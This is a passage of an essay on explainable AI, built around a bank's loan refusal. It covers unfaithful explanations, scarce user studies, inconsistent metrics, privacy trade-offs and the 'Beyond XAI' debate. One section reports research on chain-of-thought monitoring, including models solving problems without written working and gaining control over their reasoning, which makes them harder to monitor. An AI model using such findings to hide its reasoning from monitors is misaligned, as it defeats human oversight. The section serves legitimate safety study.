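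This is probably the easiest obstacle to remove, since researchers can define their terms in a paragraph. Timo Speith, a speaker at the Dagstuhl seminar, suggested that they also specify whether a person is supposed to understand the explanation, the output or the model. Nadia, for example, could understand her letter without understanding how the model works.

### Explanations that misdescribe the model

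Bove and colleagues separate failures of the system from failures in how users interpret a technically sound explanation. Their categories might look like this in the loan case:

| Origin | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Misleading: the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful | The letter cites debts, but the model relied on the postcode |
| System | Competing: parts of one explanation conflict | Large debts raise the risk, but large repayments on those debts lower it |
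| System | Unstable: similar cases get different explanations | An applicant who earns £100 less than Nadia gets a different main reason |
| System | Incompatible: different methods disagree | SHAP ranks debts first and LIME ranks income first |
| User | Mismatched: the explanation has the wrong form | Nadia gets a bar chart when she wants to know what to change |
| User | Counterintuitive: the content contradicts an expert's knowledge | A loan officer reads that long employment raised the risk |
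| User | Biased inference: the reader draws a wrong conclusion | Nadia thinks a longer letter must be more accurate |

User studies are a poor way to find unfaithful explanations, because participants see the explanation but not the computation behind it. Bove and colleagues therefore want developers to check faithfulness before anything else. Stumpf and colleagues recommend the same order. They call faithfulness "fidelity" and define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision-making. One test is to change whatever the explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes. If the letter says Nadia would have got the loan with debts of £6,000, the bank can run the model with that figure.

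Some well-known explanation methods fail simple checks. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes an experiment in which certain methods for explaining image classifiers produced similar pictures even after researchers randomised the model's parameters. In another case, a method gave almost the same explanation for why a picture of a dog might be a husky and why it might be a flute.

An explanation can pass a check and still leave questions open. The paper also discusses a language model that helped choose brain-scan protocols. When researchers removed the words that the explanation had highlighted, the model did much worse, so it did rely on them. But specialists found that the highlights often missed clinically decisive terms. The paper first says the highlights misrepresented the model's reasoning, but later acknowledges that the model itself may have been using the wrong words. In that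 case, the explanation would have correctly exposed a fault in the model.

Explanations can contradict each other without being faulty. If a model treats two similar applicants very differently, faithful explanations of the two decisions should differ too, and making them more alike would hide the unequal treatment. SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both work as designed, because they make different assumptions. Bove and colleagues find it surprising that some researchers have responded by training models to make the two methods agree, since explanations are supposed to reveal what the model does. They also warn that a dishonest developer can choose whichever explanation makes a decision look fair.

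The voice studies show how rarely researchers check their explanations. Of the 30 that Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed, six tested them on other data and one compared them with annotations. Ten only compared them informally with earlier research, and twelve did not even do that. An informal comparison is weak evidence because a heat map that highlights the frequencies doctors already associate with Parkinson's disease will look right even if the model was responding to background noise.

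### The written reasoning of language models

A language model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can be unfaithful too. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites a study of news checking in which a quarter of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct labels.

Written reasoning has nevertheless been useful for safety. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that developers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, but warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance that models cannot easily hide things in their reasoning, because they have difficulty controlling what they write there.

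By December the outlook was worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

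One of these properties is the need to write down working. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures for models solving mathematics problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes.

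OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects such changes to how developers build models. Models that predict text better after initial training also reason better without written steps. Later training by trial and error, or on text that other models wrote, can give a model more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

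A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write an honest account of how it did so. But if a problem is too hard for a model to solve without written steps, the steps must contain some of the real work. As models improve, fewer tasks offer that assurance. (The 40 minutes apply to mathematics, so they do not show whether a loan file is among those tasks.)

Greater control over written reasoning also tempts people who tailor explanations to tailor the reasoning itself. A bank could tell its model to reason in words that suit Nadia and leave out anything likely to upset her. The reasoning would then be weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision. It would be safer to keep the original reasoning as a record, write Nadia's letter separately, and check the letter by running the model on altered inputs.

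### Too few tests with people

Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and only 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, included a study with people.

The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a keyword search misses papers that describe their tests in other words. Peters and Carman, who studied cultural bias, found 206 user studies published by July 2022, but even that would be only 1.1 per cent of 18,254. Not every paper needs a user study. Presenting a faster way to calculate SHAP values, for example, involves no claim about readers, unlike saying that a method makes a model understandable.

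Existing tests are often far from real use. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* reviewed 73 papers, half of which gave a real task to the system's intended users. The rest tested laypeople on simplified or artificial tasks. The share using real tasks and intended users was higher in healthcare, at 12 of 16 papers. Participants in this field also come mostly from a few rich countries. Only 20 of the 77 studies measured how well people performed the task.

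Studies with professionals had an average of 24 participants. With 24 people split into two equal groups, the estimated difference between the groups has a margin of error of about ±0.8 standard deviations, while the average benefit of adding explanations to AI advice in Haag's analysis was only 0.09 standard deviations. Showing each person both versions would make the estimate more precise, but a study this small is still much better for finding that doctors misread a chart than for measuring whether the chart improves their decisions.

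### Explanations built for engineers

Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI systems that analyse speech for signs of conditions such as Parkinson's disease, dementia and depression. All 30 produced explanations for technical readers, and none reported formally testing them with clinicians, patients or regulators. Many systems turned the recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, and highlighted the areas that influenced the model. Nine studies mapped recordings as dots, with those the model represents similarly placed close together. A developer can use such a map to see whether the model separates healthy speakers from sick ones, but it doesn't show a doctor why the model flagged a particular patient.

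Ebraheem and colleagues attribute this partly to designers starting with available methods instead of users' needs. Developers originally created many of these methods for images or tables. About half of the studies had only technical authors, and the rest had at least one author from a field such as medicine or speech pathology. Neither group reported testing its explanations on people, so including a clinician on the team evidently does not ensure such testing.

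Speech therapists might do better with explanations they can hear, since much of their work involves listening. Ebraheem and colleagues mention a system that analyses COVID-19 coughs and produces audio explanations. This would be a sensible way to tailor explanations to a profession, but someone would still have to test whether it helps therapists catch the model's mistakes.

Technical explanations are useful to a team that is still looking for faults in its model, but they become an obstacle when the team presents them to doctors as a reason to trust the model.

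### No shared measures

In a preliminary review presented at Dagstuhl, Speith found 160 publications that together proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* found 30 in the user studies it reviewed. Of these, 11 concerned the explanation, 17 concerned people's interaction with the system, and two concerned results. Only 19 of the 73 papers used a framework that also appeared in another.

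Even studies that used the same questionnaire used different versions of it. Of four studies that used a nine-item scale for satisfaction with explanations, two kept eight items and changed the number of answer options, one kept five items, and one did not specify its version. Measures of reliance vary just as much, which makes it hard to tell why studies disagree.

Stumpf and colleagues identify three challenges: balancing technical rigour with human needs when choosing what to assess, developing consistent and reliable metrics, and fitting both the criteria and the measurements to each use. Making metrics consistent conflicts somewhat with fitting them to each use. In their view, an auditor needs explanations that are faithful and cover many cases, and how well the auditor and AI perform together is irrelevant, whereas for a loan officer joint performance matters most. No single score could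 serve both, but researchers could agree on measures for each use. For example, every study of loan officers could report separately how often they followed right and wrong advice.

In one of the seminar's case studies, participants designed an experiment in which medical experts would correct a model that classifies tumours. They recommended 20 images with only three mistakes, because more mistakes might quickly destroy the experts' trust. With so few errors for each expert to find, the researchers would need many experts to learn whether explanations helped.

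### Privacy, accuracy and cost

Explanations can also conflict with other things that people want from an AI system, such as privacy. If Nadia recognises a neighbour in one of the similar past cases that the bank shows her, the bank has revealed whether the neighbour defaulted. The bank could make the details less specific, but the comparison would then be less useful to her. Personalised explanations add a second privacy risk because they require information about the reader.

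In voice analysis, accuracy and clarity seem to conflict. Clinicians already use some acoustic measurements, such as small irregularities in pitch, so they can understand a model that relies on them. Newer models learn their own representations of sound, which Ebraheem and colleagues say perform much better but are the hardest to interpret. But the size of this advantage is doubtful. Of the 25 studies whose quality they assessed, 23 had a high risk of bias in how they evaluated their models, and six had problems with data leakage, in which information about the test data gets into the model's training. A hospital that gives up an interpretable model for a seemingly more accurate one might therefore see no improvement on its own patients.

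Good data would help settle this, but expert-annotated clinical recordings are expensive, and some of the data sets covered only about 15 people. Ebraheem and colleagues think this shortage of data may also explain why so few teams validated their explanations.

### The case for moving beyond explainable AI

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* attributes the field's difficulties to a flawed idea as well as poor execution. Its 49 authors include Kush Varshney, who co-wrote *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* five years earlier. The paper covers only explanations that developers add to an opaque model after training, not models that people can read directly.

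One of its main arguments is that a detailed account of a large neural network is too complex for most people, while a simple account leaves out or distorts what the network did. This makes it difficult to explain a whole model. But Nadia does not need the whole computation, and one true and useful fact about it, such as the effect of lower debts, may be enough.

The paper also claims that explaining an opaque model (M₁) with a simpler one (M₂) leads to a logical paradox. If M₂ represents M₁ completely and faithfully, then M₁ was understandable and needed no explanation. If it doesn't, explaining how the two are related requires a third model (M₃), then a fourth, and so on without end.

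This argument fails because people can measure how closely a copy matches the original without explaining the copy. The bank's data scientist compared the outputs of a readable copy with those of the original and found that they matched on 94 of 100 applications, without needing a third model. Counterfactuals avoid the supposed paradox because the bank can check them on the original model.

The paper's practical concerns are more persuasive. It cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the bias. That figure alone does not show whether clinicians would have done better without the explanations. The paper also points out that AI agents may choose their own tools and call on other agents, so an explanation written afterwards can leave out much of what happened.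 It recommends detailed, tamper-resistant logs instead.

Its main proposal is to verify what AI systems produce. Experts in each field would develop standard tests, certify systems under controlled conditions and keep records of their accuracy in different settings. Ordinary users would rely on the results because they trust the experts.

The paper says a universal explanation of AI would be impractical and may not be feasible at all. It says that transparency requires fitting explanations to people's age, cognition and expertise. But it then describes professionals giving guidance instead of technical explanations. A child-development specialist would turn verified AI output into advice suitable for a child, and a clinician would do the same for a patient. This is tailoring by role and setting. The paper cites no experiment that compares such guidance with a single good explanation, and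 requiring a specialist for every conversation could be expensive.

### The defence of explanations

Verification cannot replace everything that explanations do. If experts certified that the bank's model is right on 80 of 100 applications, Nadia still would not know why the bank refused her or what she could change, and EU law might still entitle her to an explanation. Experts also cannot check her refusal against the outcome, because a loan that was never made cannot be repaid or defaulted on. Even where experts can check outputs, an explanation that points to the evidence could help them decide which ones to examine closely.

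Stan and colleagues make a more modest defence than the one the position paper attacks. They treat a model's accuracy, an explanation's faithfulness, the reader's understanding and the patient's benefit as separate properties that each need their own evidence. They want researchers to compare people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same, and to measure detected errors, time and workload as well as opinions. An explanation that failed these tests would be a bad one, but its failure would not show that all other explanations are bad.

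The position paper considers a version of this reply, in which experts check the explanations, and argues that expert approval of an unfaithful explanation only creates "expert-endorsed misinformation". That is a good objection to asking doctors whether a heat map looks sensible, but it does not apply to checking an explanation against the model, as the bank does when it reruns Nadia's application with lower debts. Bove and colleagues also see no need to abandon explanations that developers add after training. They would design the model, the explanation method and the interface together, and publish a factual description of each method's assumptions.

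At the Dagstuhl seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid. The argument need not describe how the model reached the conclusion. His group's systems generate such an argument and check whether the language model accepts each fact and inference in it. An expert can inspect the argument and find a faulty step. Clark calls these explanations "faithful" because the model accepts them, but Stumpf and colleagues use "fidelity" differently in the same seminar report.

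This could work well for a medical or scientific question, where the user mainly wants to know whether the answer is right. It suits Nadia less well, because she wants to know why the bank refused her, and a sound argument for refusal would show only that the bank could reasonably have done so. Palod and colleagues' experiment also suggested that one-sided arguments are not much help to people who cannot check the answers themselves.

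The two sides agree on more than the position paper's title suggests. The paper keeps SHAP and similar methods as tools for developers and accepts that explanations sometimes increase trust. The two sides disagree mostly about what to give people who aren't developers.

### What tailoring could fix

Tailoring most directly addresses explanations whose form doesn't suit their reader, including the engineers' charts in voice research. The right form may depend more on the reader's task than on their personality. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* describes interviews about two AI systems in finance, both of which gave non-technical staff a score and a list of the most important factors. Fraud investigators said the list was not enough, because they have to combine the factors into a plausible story of what happened. People involved in credit approval did not mention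 this need, probably because they check factors one by one. A company could tailor explanations to these tasks without measuring anybody's personality.

Tailoring can also reduce misreadings if designers find out which labels or charts confuse a particular group. Tailoring is riskier when the explanation contradicts what the reader believes. Bove and colleagues mention methods that build the user's knowledge into the explanation. If a loan officer is sure that long employment always lowers risk, an explanation fitted to that belief might leave out that the model counted it as raising risk. The officer most needs to see that information because it may reveal a fault.

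Tailoring the format of an explanation does not make it faithful to the model, and it can make deception easier. When SHAP and LIME disagree, a bank could send Nadia the less embarrassing result and say it chose the version that suited her best. The bank could guard against this by choosing the method before seeing its results and recording that choice for the regulator.

Tailoring explanations to different users does not give the field agreed definitions or shared measures, and it makes the shortage of user tests worse. Testing five versions, each on its own group of users, takes about five times as many participants as testing one version with the same precision. A hospital that can recruit only 24 specialists would usually learn more by testing one explanation with all of them than by dividing them among several.
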